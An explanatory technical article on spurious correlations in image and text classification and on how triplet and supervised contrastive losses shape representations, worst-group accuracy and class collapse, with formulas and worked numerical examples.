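# Contrastive learning against spurious correlations: triplet loss and supervised contrastive objectives in classification

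## What is a spurious correlation, and how is reliance on one measured?

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. For example, an image classifier trained to name the object in a picture can do well on such data by using the background instead. Researchers have proposed contrastive learning, in which a neural network learns by comparing examples, as a way to make classifiers ignore such correlations.

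The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it to contain a spurious correlation. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

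The background here is the cue, a feature that correlates with the label but doesn't define the class. The bird's shape, bill and plumage are core features, which define the class and stay predictive when the background changes. Each combination of class and cue value is a group, so Waterbirds has four. A waterbird on water is a cue-aligned example because it has the usual background for its class, and a waterbird on land is a cue-conflicting one. Other names for the cue in the literature are "shortcut", "bias feature" and "spurious attribute", and the aligned and conflicting groups are also called "majority" and "minority" groups.

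A dataset can contain spurious cues that nobody added deliberately. In their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trace most cases to the way people select data, which can over-represent some groups or produce a sample too small to rule out a simpler explanation of the labels. In their medical example, networks for detecting pneumonia relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease.

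### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts the network's weights to minimise the average loss over the training set. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. It is usually cross-entropy, which is low when the network gives the right label a high probability. Every example counts equally, so a group with few examples has little effect on the result.

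Some invented counts show what this can hide. Take 1,000 new photographs in which four birds out of five are landbirds and 95% of each class has its usual background. A rule that never looks at the bird, and calls everything on water a waterbird, gets 950 of them right. A trained network will normally pick up something about birds as well, and might do this:

| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
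|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 760 | 755 | 99.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 40 | 28 | 70.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 190 | 185 | 97.4% |
| Waterbirds on land | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97.0% |

The network's average accuracy is 97.0%, but it misclassifies eight of the ten waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any group, here 20%. The average also depends on the mix of test images. The same network would score about 79% if each class were split evenly between the two backgrounds.

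Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a common image network, with ERM on Waterbirds and measured 97.3% average accuracy but only 60.0% on the worst group. On the training images, the network was almost always right in every group, including the smallest, which has only 56 images of waterbirds on land. It presumably memorised those 56 images without learning from them what a waterbird looks like.

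The 60.0% depends on how the network is trained, not only on the dataset. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevents memorising, average accuracy hardly changed (95.7%) but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%. Stopping training after a single pass through the data gave a worst-group accuracy of 6.7%. More recently, *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) reports 56.5% on waterbirds on land, against 97.3% on landbirds on land. An improvement "over ERM" therefore means little unless one knows how carefully the ERM network used for comparison was tuned.

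A low score on one group also doesn't prove by itself that the network relies on the cue. In *WILDS*, a collection of benchmarks for data that change between training and use, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) point out that accuracy can drop because the new examples are harder. This is less of a concern for Waterbirds because the same kinds of bird appear on both backgrounds, so differences between the birds are unlikely to explain a large gap in accuracy between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

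Accuracy describes the network's output, but researchers also examine its representation (or embedding), the vector that the network computes for an input just before the final classification layer. They usually do this with a linear probe. They freeze the network, compute representations for a set of examples, and train a linear classifier on them to predict some property. Probing for the class tests whether the representation contains the core features in usable form, and probing for the background tests whether it contains the spurious cue.

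These measurements can disagree. If a representation fully encodes a cue such as the background but the final layer gives it almost no weight, a probe will detect the cue even though worst-group accuracy is high. A successful probe therefore shows that the representation contains the cue, but not that the classifier uses it.

Under ERM, the representation itself tends to shift towards the cue. In *Correct-N-Contrast*, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022) trained networks to sort coloured digits into five classes. The representations depended mainly on the digit when colour was unrelated to class, but heavily on colour when 95% of the training images had the colour assigned to their class, even though the training labels concerned only digits.

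### Why networks take up simple cues first

On Waterbirds, a network that recognised birds perfectly would have a lower training loss than one that relied on the background, so minimising the average loss does not by itself explain why networks use the background. The other part of the explanation is simplicity bias. Ye and colleagues describe this as deep networks tending to learn simpler patterns, even when a more complex one predicts the label just as well.

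*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that this happens in a small artificial problem. Each input is a list of d entries, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two entries differ and −1 if they agree. This exclusive-or (XOR) function serves as the core feature, and neither entry alone predicts the label. The third entry is the cue, which equals the label in most examples and is its opposite in a small share λ of them. The remaining entries are noise. The network has one hidden layer and learns by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of examples.

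At first the weights for both features grow by a roughly constant factor per step, but the cue has a large early lead. It is a single entry that matches the label, so it pushes the weights directly, while the corresponding push towards the XOR pair is smaller by a factor of about √d. Soon the network's predictions follow the cue almost entirely. From then on, the cue-aligned examples, which are nearly all of the data, are classified correctly by a wide margin and produce only tiny corrections. This leaves very little to drive learning of the core feature, so its growth is exponentially suppressed.

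According to the theorem, accuracy tends to 1 on cue-aligned examples and to 0 on cue-conflicting ones as d grows. This holds with about as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR if the cue were absent.

The proof requires an extreme correlation, in which λ shrinks towards zero as d grows, and most datasets are not like that. For a fixed λ, LaBonte and Muthukumar provide simulations and an idealised calculation for a single neuron. With d = 100 and one cue-conflicting example in ten, the cue still suppressed the core feature. With a larger share of conflicting examples, some neurons learned XOR later in training, and the network could eventually classify both kinds of example correctly, though other neurons still encoded the cue. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) had earlier reported the same pattern in experiments, where a simpler or stronger cue slowed the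 learning of core features and the network retained the cue even after learning them fully.

A spurious cue can lower worst-group accuracy as long as it is easier to learn than the class, even if it is not trivially easy. Joshi, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Improving Worst-Group Generalization in Presence of Spurious Features*, made two versions of an image dataset called SpuCoSun, one with a cue that networks learn very early and one with a cue that takes longer to learn. Models trained with ERM reached about 96% average accuracy on both versions, but their worst-group accuracy was 21.9% with the cue learned early and 29.3% with the cue learned later.

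*Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* (2026) reports that larger learning rates and smaller batches make networks rely less on spurious cues, and that gradient descent on the full dataset does not have this benefit. The paper includes a proof for linear models and experiments on deep networks.

If a spurious feature is perfectly correlated with the intended one in the training data, the labels fit both equally well. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose, using only Spanish code and English prose. When tested on English code and Spanish prose, the model classified by language.

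### The datasets that recur

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images, which Sagawa and colleagues made by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. The test set splits each class evenly between land and water backgrounds, and they weight each group by its share of the training data when computing average accuracy. Some of the original labels are wrong, and *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) also reports results on a corrected version. It shows that most methods lose worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within the minority group changes, so a good score on the standard test set may not carry over even to other waterbirds on land.

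CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The network usually has to predict whether the hair is blond or dark. The spurious cue is gender, since only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues found that a network trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) had an average accuracy of 94.8% but a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%.

Colored MNIST is the name of several datasets that add colour to the handwritten digits of MNIST. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses red and green, and the task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agrees with the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images, and an ERM network scored 87.4% in training and 17.1% at test. Because of the flipped labels, colour predicts the training labels better than digit shape does,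 which makes this a harsher test than one of simplicity bias, where a model favours colour because it is easier to learn. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim and colleagues, 2018) uses ten colours, one for each digit, and varies how tightly the shades cluster.

Biased-MNIST, from Bahng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, colours the background of each digit. Every digit has a usual colour, which an image receives with probability ρ, and otherwise it receives one of the other nine. A value of ρ = 1 makes colour and digit inseparable, and ρ = 0.1 makes them unrelated. An ordinary network scored 100% on test images with the same colour pattern as its training data, but on images with unrelated colours the result depended steeply on ρ:

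| ρ in training | Accuracy with unrelated colours |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 10.4% |
| 0.997 | 33.4% |
| 0.995 | 72.1% |
| 0.99 | 89.1% |

The first figure is about what guessing would give. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so roughly 60 of them conflict with the cue in the top row and roughly 600 in the bottom row. Results at different values of ρ are hardly comparable.

CivilComments is the main text dataset. The version by Koh and colleagues holds about 450,000 online comments, which a classifier must label as toxic or non-toxic. The cue is the mention of a demographic identity. Eight identities and two labels give 16 groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. *Fisher-Glass Learning* reports an accuracy of 44.0% on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity, so the classifier flagged more than half of them as toxic.

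### Learning by comparison

Cross-entropy is computed separately for each example, so it has no term that directly requires a gull over the sea and a gull in a forest to have similar representations. Contrastive methods impose this kind of requirement using a reference example, called the anchor, a positive that should lie near it in the representation, and a negative that should lie far from it. In classification, a positive is normally another example of the same class, and a negative is an example of a different class. The triplet loss and the supervised contrastive loss are two ways to express these requirements as a quantity to minimise.

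A triplet loss can discourage reliance on the background when its examples are well chosen. Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water, the positive a waterbird on land and the negative a landbird on water. A network that represents only the background will place the anchor close to the negative and far from the positive, so the loss will be high. To lower it, the network has to represent something about the birds. Zhang and colleagues use such pairs, pulling together examples of one class with different cues and pushing apart examples of different classes with the same cue. In their coloured-digit experiments, as the correlation grew stronger, worst-group accuracy fell and ERM networks placed same-class images of different colours further apart, a distance that a contrastive loss acts on directly.

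The trio works because of its backgrounds, which can't be chosen from class labels alone. It needs one same-cue pair (two examples that share a cue value, whatever their classes) and one different-cue pair. The term "bias-aligned" has two meanings in this literature. *Unbiased Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Barbano, Dufumier and colleagues, 2022) uses it for an example that shares the anchor's cue, whereas most authors use it for an example with the usual cue for its own class. If the anchor is a waterbird on water, a landbird on water is bias-aligned by the first definition but bias-conflicting by the second.

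## How do the triplet loss and the supervised contrastive loss work?

The triplet loss takes an anchor, a positive and a negative, and compares two distances. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network with this version:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; \|f(a)-f(p)\|^2 - \|f(a)-f(n)\|^2 + m\right)$$

Here $f(a)$, $f(p)$ and $f(n)$ are the representations of the anchor, positive and negative. Each is a vector of length 1, so the squared distance between two of them lies between 0 and 4. The first term is the squared distance from the anchor to the positive, and reducing it pulls the two together. The second term, the squared distance from the anchor to the negative, is subtracted, so the loss falls as the negative moves away. Once the squared distance to the negative exceeds the squared distance to the positive by at least the margin $m$, which is 0.2 in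 FaceNet, the loss is zero and the triplet no longer changes the network.

Suppose a network mostly represents the background, and the anchor is a waterbird on water. Another waterbird on water might lie at a squared distance of 0.3 from the anchor, and a landbird on land at 1.2. With a margin of 0.2, this triplet gives 0.3 − 1.2 + 0.2 = −0.7, so its loss is 0. If the positive is instead a waterbird on land at 1.1 and the negative is a landbird on water at 0.4, the loss is 1.1 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.9, and training will change the network to reduce it.

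*In Defense of the Triplet Loss for Person Re-Identification* (Hermans, Beyer and Leibe, 2017) traces the idea behind the triplet loss to Weinberger and Saul's large-margin nearest neighbour method, which predates deep learning and classifies a point by the labels of the points around it. Before training, that method fixes a few same-class "target neighbours" for each point. Training then pulls these neighbours closer and pushes points from other classes farther away than them by at least a margin. A class can therefore stay in several separate clusters, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. FaceNet instead lets any two images of a person serve as anchor and positive, which draws each person's images into one cluster. The images need not coincide, as long as they are closer to each other than to anyone else's.

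### Choosing the triplets

The number of possible triplets grows with the cube of the number of images. Even a dataset as small as Waterbirds has about 20 billion. A network soon satisfies most of them, and satisfied triplets add nothing to the loss, so the results depend heavily on which triplets one selects for training. This selection is called mining.

Hermans and colleagues compared several ways to choose triplets for person re-identification, the task of finding the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. The simplest is to draw them at random. Offline hard mining searches a large part of the dataset for triplets that the current network gets wrong, which raised their training time from 7 to 20 hours. Batch-hard mining avoids this separate search by filling each batch with a few images of each of several people, then matching each image with its farthest positive and nearest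 negative in that batch. Batch-all uses every triplet in the batch. The scores below are mean average precision, which is high when a search for a person ranks that person's images first.

| Strategy | m = 0.1 | m = 0.2 | m = 0.5 | m = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.8 | 41.7 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Offline hard | 16.6 | 61.4 | 32.0 | 41.5 |
| Batch-hard | 65.1 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 63.8 |
| Batch-all | 59.4 | 60.5 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
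| Batch-all, averaging only non-zero losses | 63.3 | 64.3 | 64.4 | 64.1 |

Offline mining worked well at one margin but got stuck at two others. Batch-hard mining hardly depended on the margin. Much of batch-all mining's deficit came from satisfied triplets, whose losses of zero diluted the average.

Schroff and colleagues also found that the hardest negatives could make training collapse early on, leaving a network that maps every face to the same point. They instead used semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the positive is, but by less than the margin. With a positive at 0.3 and a margin of 0.2, a semi-hard negative lies between 0.3 and 0.5. Positives can also be chosen by their distance from the anchor. *Improved Embeddings with Easy Positive Triplet Mining* (2019) pairs each anchor with its nearest positive, which clusters classes much less tightly than using the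 farthest positive does.

Training on the hardest negatives causes two problems. Some of these images are mislabelled or badly photographed, and a search for the hardest cases across a whole dataset will keep finding them. The model can also reduce its loss by giving every image the same representation. The distances from the anchor to the positive and to the negative are then both zero, so every triplet's loss equals the margin. That is lower than the loss for a triplet whose negative is closer than its positive.

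Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, identified two further mechanisms. First, the gradient step for a negative subtracts a little of the anchor's vector from it. If the two vectors nearly coincide, this mostly shortens the negative's vector, and rescaling it to length 1 undoes the change. Second, because the weights are shared, an update that moves the anchor towards its positive tends to move nearby points the same way, including the negative. To avoid this, they drop the positive from the loss whenever the negative is closer to the anchor than the positive is, and only push the negative away.

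Hermans and colleagues attribute the success of batch-hard mining to small batches, in which the hardest example is usually only moderately hard compared with the whole dataset. *Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) predicts collapse when a batch has many more examples than the representation has dimensions. FaceNet and Hermans and colleagues both used 128 dimensions, but FaceNet's batches had about 1,800 images and theirs had 72. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of batch size, because Hermans and colleagues also used plain distances after noticing that squared ones made collapse more likely.

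### InfoNCE and SupCon

InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), compares the positive with many negatives at once. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (2026) still describes it as the standard contrastive objective. In the now common form, which *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) also uses, the loss for one anchor is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(s_p/\tau)}{\exp(s_p/\tau) + \sum_n \exp(s_n/\tau)}$$

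where $s_p$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and its positive, and each $s_n$ is the similarity between the anchor and one negative. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2$s$, so high similarity means a short distance. The fraction acts as the probability of picking the positive out of all the candidates, and the loss is the cross-entropy for that choice. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that controls how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity.

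InfoNCE does not need class labels. In self-supervised learning, the positive is usually a second copy of the anchor image with random changes such as cropping or altered colours, and all other images are negatives. That makes two gulls each other's negatives. Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, adapted the loss to labelled data by treating every example of the anchor's class as a positive. Their SupCon loss for one anchor can be written as

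$$L = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \log q_p, \qquad q_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in A} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The symbols are:

- $s_j$ is the cosine similarity between the anchor and example $j$. It equals the dot product of their vectors $z$ and $z_j$, which are scaled to length 1.
- $A$ is the set of all examples in the batch except the anchor.
- $P$ is the set of those with the anchor's label, and $|P|$ is their number.
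- $q_j$ is the share of example $j$ in the total over $A$, like the fraction in InfoNCE.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, as in InfoNCE.

Every example serves as the anchor in turn, and the total loss is the sum over anchors. Each image enters the batch as two altered copies, so an anchor always has at least one positive.

The average over positives stands outside the logarithm, and Khosla and colleagues also tried it inside:

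$$L_{in} = -\log \Big( \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} q_p \Big)$$

A small invented batch shows the difference. The anchor is again a waterbird on water, the temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, and the other four examples have the similarities $s$ to the anchor listed below. Each example's share is its $\exp(s/\tau)$ divided by the sum over all four.

| Example | Similarity | exp(s/0.1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
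| Waterbird on water (positive) | 0.9 | 8,103 | 0.950 |
| Waterbird on land (positive) | 0.3 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Landbird on water (negative) | 0.6 | 403 | 0.047 |
| Landbird on land (negative) | 0.0 | 1 | 0.0001 |

With the average outside the logarithm, the near positive contributes −log 0.950 = 0.05 and the far one −log 0.0024 = 6.05, so the loss is 3.05. With the average inside, we average the two shares first, and the loss is −log 0.476 = 0.74. The lowest value either loss can reach with two positives is log 2, or 0.69. The inside version is therefore close to its minimum, even though the waterbird on land is farther from the anchor than the landbird on water.

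On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-50 scored 78.7% with the average outside the logarithm and 67.4% with it inside. But the gap depends on the set-up. The outside version scored only about one point higher in *UniMoCo* (2021), which used a stored queue of 65,536 examples instead of Khosla and colleagues' batch of 6,144.

### Which examples weigh most

The gradient shows how each example moves the anchor. Training moves against the gradient, and from the formula that Khosla and colleagues derive, the direction of movement is

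$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\sum_{p \in P} (w_p - q_p)\, z_p - \sum_{n \in N} q_n z_n\Big)$$

where $N$ is the set of negatives and $q_p$ and $q_n$ are the shares from the table. $w_p$ is $1/|P|$ when the average is outside the logarithm. When it is inside, $w_p$ is the positive's share among the positives alone. The anchor therefore moves towards a positive with weight $w_p - q_p$ and away from a negative with weight $q_n$. For the batch above, leaving out the common factor $1/\tau$, the weights are as follows, with a minus sign for a push away:

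| Example | Average outside, τ = 0.1 | Average inside, τ = 0.1 | Average outside, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (positive) | −0.450 | +0.047 | +0.004 |
| Waterbird on land (positive) | +0.498 | +0.0001 | +0.351 |
| Landbird on water (negative) | −0.047 | −0.047 | −0.272 |
| Landbird on land (negative) | −0.0001 | −0.0001 | −0.082 |

When the average is inside the logarithm, the pull towards the near positive is about 400 times as strong as the pull towards the far one. Khosla and colleagues blame this bias for the poor results of this version of the loss. The factor $1/|P|$ inside the logarithm only adds a constant to the loss, so it cannot even out the positives. When the average is outside the logarithm, the far positive gets the strongest pull, and the near positive repels the anchor because it already has more than its half share of the total.

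Rescaling embeddings to length 1 adds to the emphasis on hard cases. Each push or pull can turn the anchor only through its component at right angles to the anchor. That component is proportional to $\sqrt{1-s^2}$, where $s$ is the other example's similarity to the anchor. This factor is 0.44 for the positive at similarity 0.9 and 0.95 for the one at 0.3. SupCon therefore has a form of hard mining built in, so Khosla and colleagues didn't need a separate search for hard examples.

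The temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss favors negatives that are similar to the anchor. The ratio between two negatives' weights is $\exp(\Delta s/\tau)$, where $\Delta s$ is the difference in their similarities to the anchor. The landbird on water outweighs the landbird on land by 403 to 1 at a temperature of 0.1, but only by 3.3 to 1 at 0.5. A low temperature therefore concentrates the loss on the most similar negatives, which for a network that relies on the background are mostly birds of the other class on the same background. Khosla and colleagues found that 0.1 gave the best ImageNet accuracy and that much lower values made training numerically unstable.

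InfoNCE with a single negative reduces to $\log(1 + \exp((s_n - s_p)/\tau))$. This has the same form as the "soft-margin" triplet loss of Hermans and colleagues, which decreases gradually instead of reaching zero at a fixed margin. Khosla and colleagues also derive the ordinary triplet loss with a margin of $2\tau$, but two of their approximations hold in different ranges, so the match is loose. In their experiments, ImageNet accuracy rose with the number of positives allowed per anchor, from 69.3% with one (always the other copy of the same image) to 76.6% with three and 78.5% with no limit, which gave each anchor about 13 positives.

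### The margin view

Barbano and colleagues put these losses in one framework by asking which inequalities each of them enforces. Write $s_i^+$ for the anchor's similarity to positive $i$ and $s_j^-$ for its similarity to negative $j$. The basic contrastive condition is

$$s_j^- - s_i^+ \leq -\epsilon \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j$$

Every positive must be more similar to the anchor than every negative is, by at least a margin $\epsilon$. A triplet loss penalises violations one triplet at a time. InfoNCE uses one positive, sets $\epsilon$ to zero, and penalises a smooth approximation to the largest violation over all negatives. The temperature only rescales the similarities.

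SupCon enforces a second condition as well, because the other positives also appear in its denominator:

$$s_t^+ - s_i^+ \leq 0 \quad \text{for all positives } i \text{ and } t$$

This must also hold with $i$ and $t$ swapped, so all positives must be equally similar to the anchor. That is why the near positive repelled the anchor in the example. Barbano and colleagues call the condition non-contrastive because it does not involve negatives, and say that on its own it would collapse each class to a single point.

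Putting the average inside the logarithm gives a much weaker condition: only the most similar positive must have a higher similarity than the most similar negative. The invented batch meets this condition, since 0.9 is greater than 0.6. But the batch violates the basic contrastive condition, because the waterbird on land has a similarity of only 0.3.

Removing the other positives from the denominator keeps the basic condition for every positive but drops the requirement of equality. *Perfectly Balanced* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2022) uses such a variant, and Barbano and colleagues' ε-SupInfoNCE loss adds an adjustable margin to it. Papers do not always distinguish these variants from SupCon, so readers can't tell from the name alone which conditions a method enforces.

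### From a contrastive loss to a classifier

A contrastive loss trains an encoder to produce representations, but classification still requires a final layer. Khosla and colleagues therefore train in two stages. In the first, an encoder turns each image into a 2,048-dimensional representation, a small projection network maps this to 128 dimensions, and the SupCon loss is computed on the result. They then discard the projection network, freeze the encoder and train a linear classifier on the 2,048-dimensional representations with cross-entropy. They trained a ResNet-50 encoder for 350 epochs (passes through the data), but ten can be enough for the classifier.

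The alternative is to train everything at once on a weighted sum,

$$L = L_{CE} + \lambda L_{con}$$

where $L_{CE}$ is the cross-entropy of a classification layer, $L_{con}$ is the contrastive loss and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Both losses then shape the encoder. Balanced contrastive learning, a method for datasets with many rare classes, is built this way, with a classification branch and a contrastive branch on a shared network.

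Worst-group accuracy depends on the training recipe and the data used for the last layer, as well as on the contrastive loss. In the two-stage recipe, cross-entropy cannot change the representation, but it still determines how the last layer uses it. If the representation encodes both the bird and the background, a last layer trained on the original, correlated data can give weight to both. If the two losses are instead combined in a weighted sum, cross-entropy can also make the representation encode the background.

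### Accuracy on balanced and imbalanced data

Khosla and colleagues presented SupCon as a more accurate replacement for cross-entropy, but the gains were small. With a ResNet-50, SupCon scored 78.7% on ImageNet, against 78.2% for the best cross-entropy result with the same augmentation. On two collections of small images, it scored 96.0% against 95.0% (CIFAR-10) and 76.5% against 75.3% (CIFAR-100). It was also slightly more robust to noise and blur, but did no better than cross-entropy on 12 other image datasets. None of these tests involved a known spurious cue.

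These benchmarks have many classes of similar size, whereas Waterbirds and CelebA each have two classes of unequal size. In *A Tale of Two Classes*, Mildenberger, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested SupCon on seven two-class datasets and found that it did badly when one class was rare. They compared it with cross-entropy weighted to compensate for class frequency. For SupCon, they trained the final layer on a small balanced sample. All test sets below were balanced, so guessing would score 50%. The task here is to tell oaks from another group of plants.

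| Share of the rarer class in training | Weighted cross-entropy | SupCon | Supervised Minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 81.1% | 93.7% | – |
| 5% | 61.4% | 56.2% | 89.8% |
| 1% | 60.1% | 54.4% | 85.4% |

On insects and mammals, SupCon also fell behind cross-entropy at minority shares of 5% and 1%, by 0.4 to 7.5 points. The crossover is at a minority share of about 20% in the main text, but between 7.5% and 10% in the supplement. The cross-entropy networks may also have been poorly tuned, since SupCon's 12-point advantage on balanced data is far larger than any Khosla and colleagues found. The fall in SupCon's own accuracy, from 93.7% to 56.2%, doesn't depend on the comparison with cross-entropy.

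The gradient explains the failure. Mildenberger and colleagues measured the outputs of untrained ResNet-50 networks and found that nearly all images had almost the same representation, with cosine similarities above 0.99. When representations are this similar, every example has a share of about $1/|A|$, where $|A|$ is the number of examples besides the anchor, so the total pull towards the positives is $1 - |P|/|A|$, the fraction of negatives. In their batches of 256 images, or 512 copies, an anchor from the common class has about 255 negatives when the classes are balanced, but only about five when the rarer class makes up 1%. The total pull therefore drops from about 1/2 to about 1/100, and the representations stay close together.

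The Supervised Minority method applies SupCon only to anchors from the rare class. For the common class it uses the self-supervised loss, in which the only positive is the anchor's other copy, so the anchor always has negatives to be pushed away from. A second method pulls the two classes towards fixed, opposite points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) sorts earlier fixes into three types: changing how often each class is sampled, changing the weights in the loss, and changing which pairs the loss compares.

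About 23% of the training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds, close to the higher of the two crossover estimates, so class imbalance alone could impair SupCon on this dataset. The risk is smaller for a network that starts from ImageNet weights. Mildenberger and colleagues measured an average similarity of only 0.09 in such a network, so it does not start in the bunched state that their explanation requires. Balancing the classes does not remove the background cue, because a batch with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds can still show 95% of each on its usual background.

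## What do these losses do to the learned representation?

SupCon pulls the examples of each class together and pushes the classes apart. In *Dissecting Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Graf, Hofer and colleagues (2021) proved that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when all training examples of a class have the same representation and the points for the different classes form a regular simplex. Researchers call the first condition class collapse.

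A regular simplex is a set of points on a sphere that are all equally far from one another and whose average is the centre. Two classes sit at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle, and four form a tetrahedron. The similarity $s$ between any two of the $K$ points follows from the fact that their vectors add up to zero. If each vector has length 1, the squared length of the sum is $K + K(K-1)s$, and setting this to zero gives

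$$s = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With two classes, the similarity between them is therefore −1. With three, each pair has a similarity of −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees. On Waterbirds, the ideal network would map every training waterbird to one point, whatever its species or background, and every landbird to the opposite point.

The proof uses the fact that the loss is convex in the similarities, so uneven similarities give a higher loss than even ones with the same average. The best arrangement for a batch depends on how many examples of each class it contains, and no arrangement is best for all batches. Graf and colleagues therefore sum over all possible batches, which gives a lower bound that the loss can reach only if every class has collapsed, the representations average to zero, and all pairs of classes are equally similar. In a numerical check with 12 points in three classes, gradient descent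 reached a loss of 12.12016, against a predicted minimum of 12.12015.

The theorem assumes classes of equal size, at least $K-1$ dimensions, and an encoder that can place any image anywhere. Because of this last assumption, the proof doesn't depend on what the images contain, and the minimum is the same whether 50% or 95% of the waterbirds are on water.

Cross-entropy has the same ideal arrangement if the representations have limited length, and its version of the effect is called neural collapse. In practice, a ResNet-18 trained with SupCon on CIFAR-10 came closer to this arrangement than one trained with cross-entropy, with tighter classes and class averages nearer to a simplex. In that experiment, Graf and colleagues applied SupCon directly to the encoder's output. Khosla and colleagues' two-stage recipe instead applies it to the output of a projection network that is later discarded.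 That network could remove information about the background while the representation the classifier uses still contains it.

The triplet loss doesn't require collapse. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues, 2026) notes that a collapsed arrangement also minimises this loss, but other arrangements may too. Once every triplet satisfies the margin, waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land can remain apart.

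### Why collapse might remove a cue

The background divides each class into two subclasses, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land. If waterbirds have the same representation on either background, no classifier that uses it can treat the two groups differently. This suggests that SupCon could remove a spurious cue without anyone identifying it, because collapse erases every difference within a class.

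A linear probe can test for this collapse, but it has to compare birds of the same class. A probe trained on all the Waterbirds training images could predict the background with about 95% accuracy from a fully collapsed representation, because class alone predicts the background that well. If the probe is restricted to waterbirds, it should do no better than guessing when the representation has collapsed.

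The argument also requires collapse on new images, but Graf and colleagues' theorem concerns training images. Assuming that every new waterbird will be mapped to the waterbird point would amount to assuming perfect classification. To close the gap between groups, it would be enough for new waterbirds to have the same distribution of representations on both backgrounds, which is a weaker condition.

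### Training images and new images

Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, studied when collapse carries over to new examples. In their model, each input is a sum of features and noise:

$$x = y\phi_1 v_1 + (y_{\text{sub}}\phi_2 + \mu)v_2 + \rho\phi_k v_k + \xi$$

The vectors $v_1, v_2, \dots$ are separate directions in the input, and each $\phi$ is the strength of a feature. The class $y$, the subclass $y_{\text{sub}}$ and the value $\rho$ of an irrelevant feature are each +1 or −1. In the paper's example, the class is dog or cat, the subclass is fluffy or not fluffy, and the irrelevant feature is a background such as grass or forest. Each input has one irrelevant feature, chosen at random. The constant $\mu$ lets the subclass feature have a non-zero average, and $\xi$ is noise.

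They assume that every combination of class, subclass and irrelevant feature is equally common. The encoder is linear, $f(x) = Wx + b$, and the loss is a simplified relative of SupCon called the supervised spectral contrastive loss:

$$L = -2\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)^\top f(x^+)] + \mathbb{E}[(f(x)^\top f(x^-))^2]$$

Here $x$ and $x^+$ belong to the same class, $x^-$ is any training example, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. The first term pulls examples of the same class together, and the second keeps the representations from all pointing the same way. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2025) objects that practitioners rarely use this loss.

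Every solution that minimises the loss gives all training examples of a class the same representation. But Xue and colleagues prove that some of these solutions separate the subclasses of new examples almost perfectly. This is possible because the inputs have far more dimensions than there are training examples, so each example almost certainly has its noise in an entry of its own. The weights can respond strongly to fluffiness, while an extra weight on each training example's noise entry cancels the response for that example. A new example has its noise in a different entry, so the extra weights don't cancel its response.

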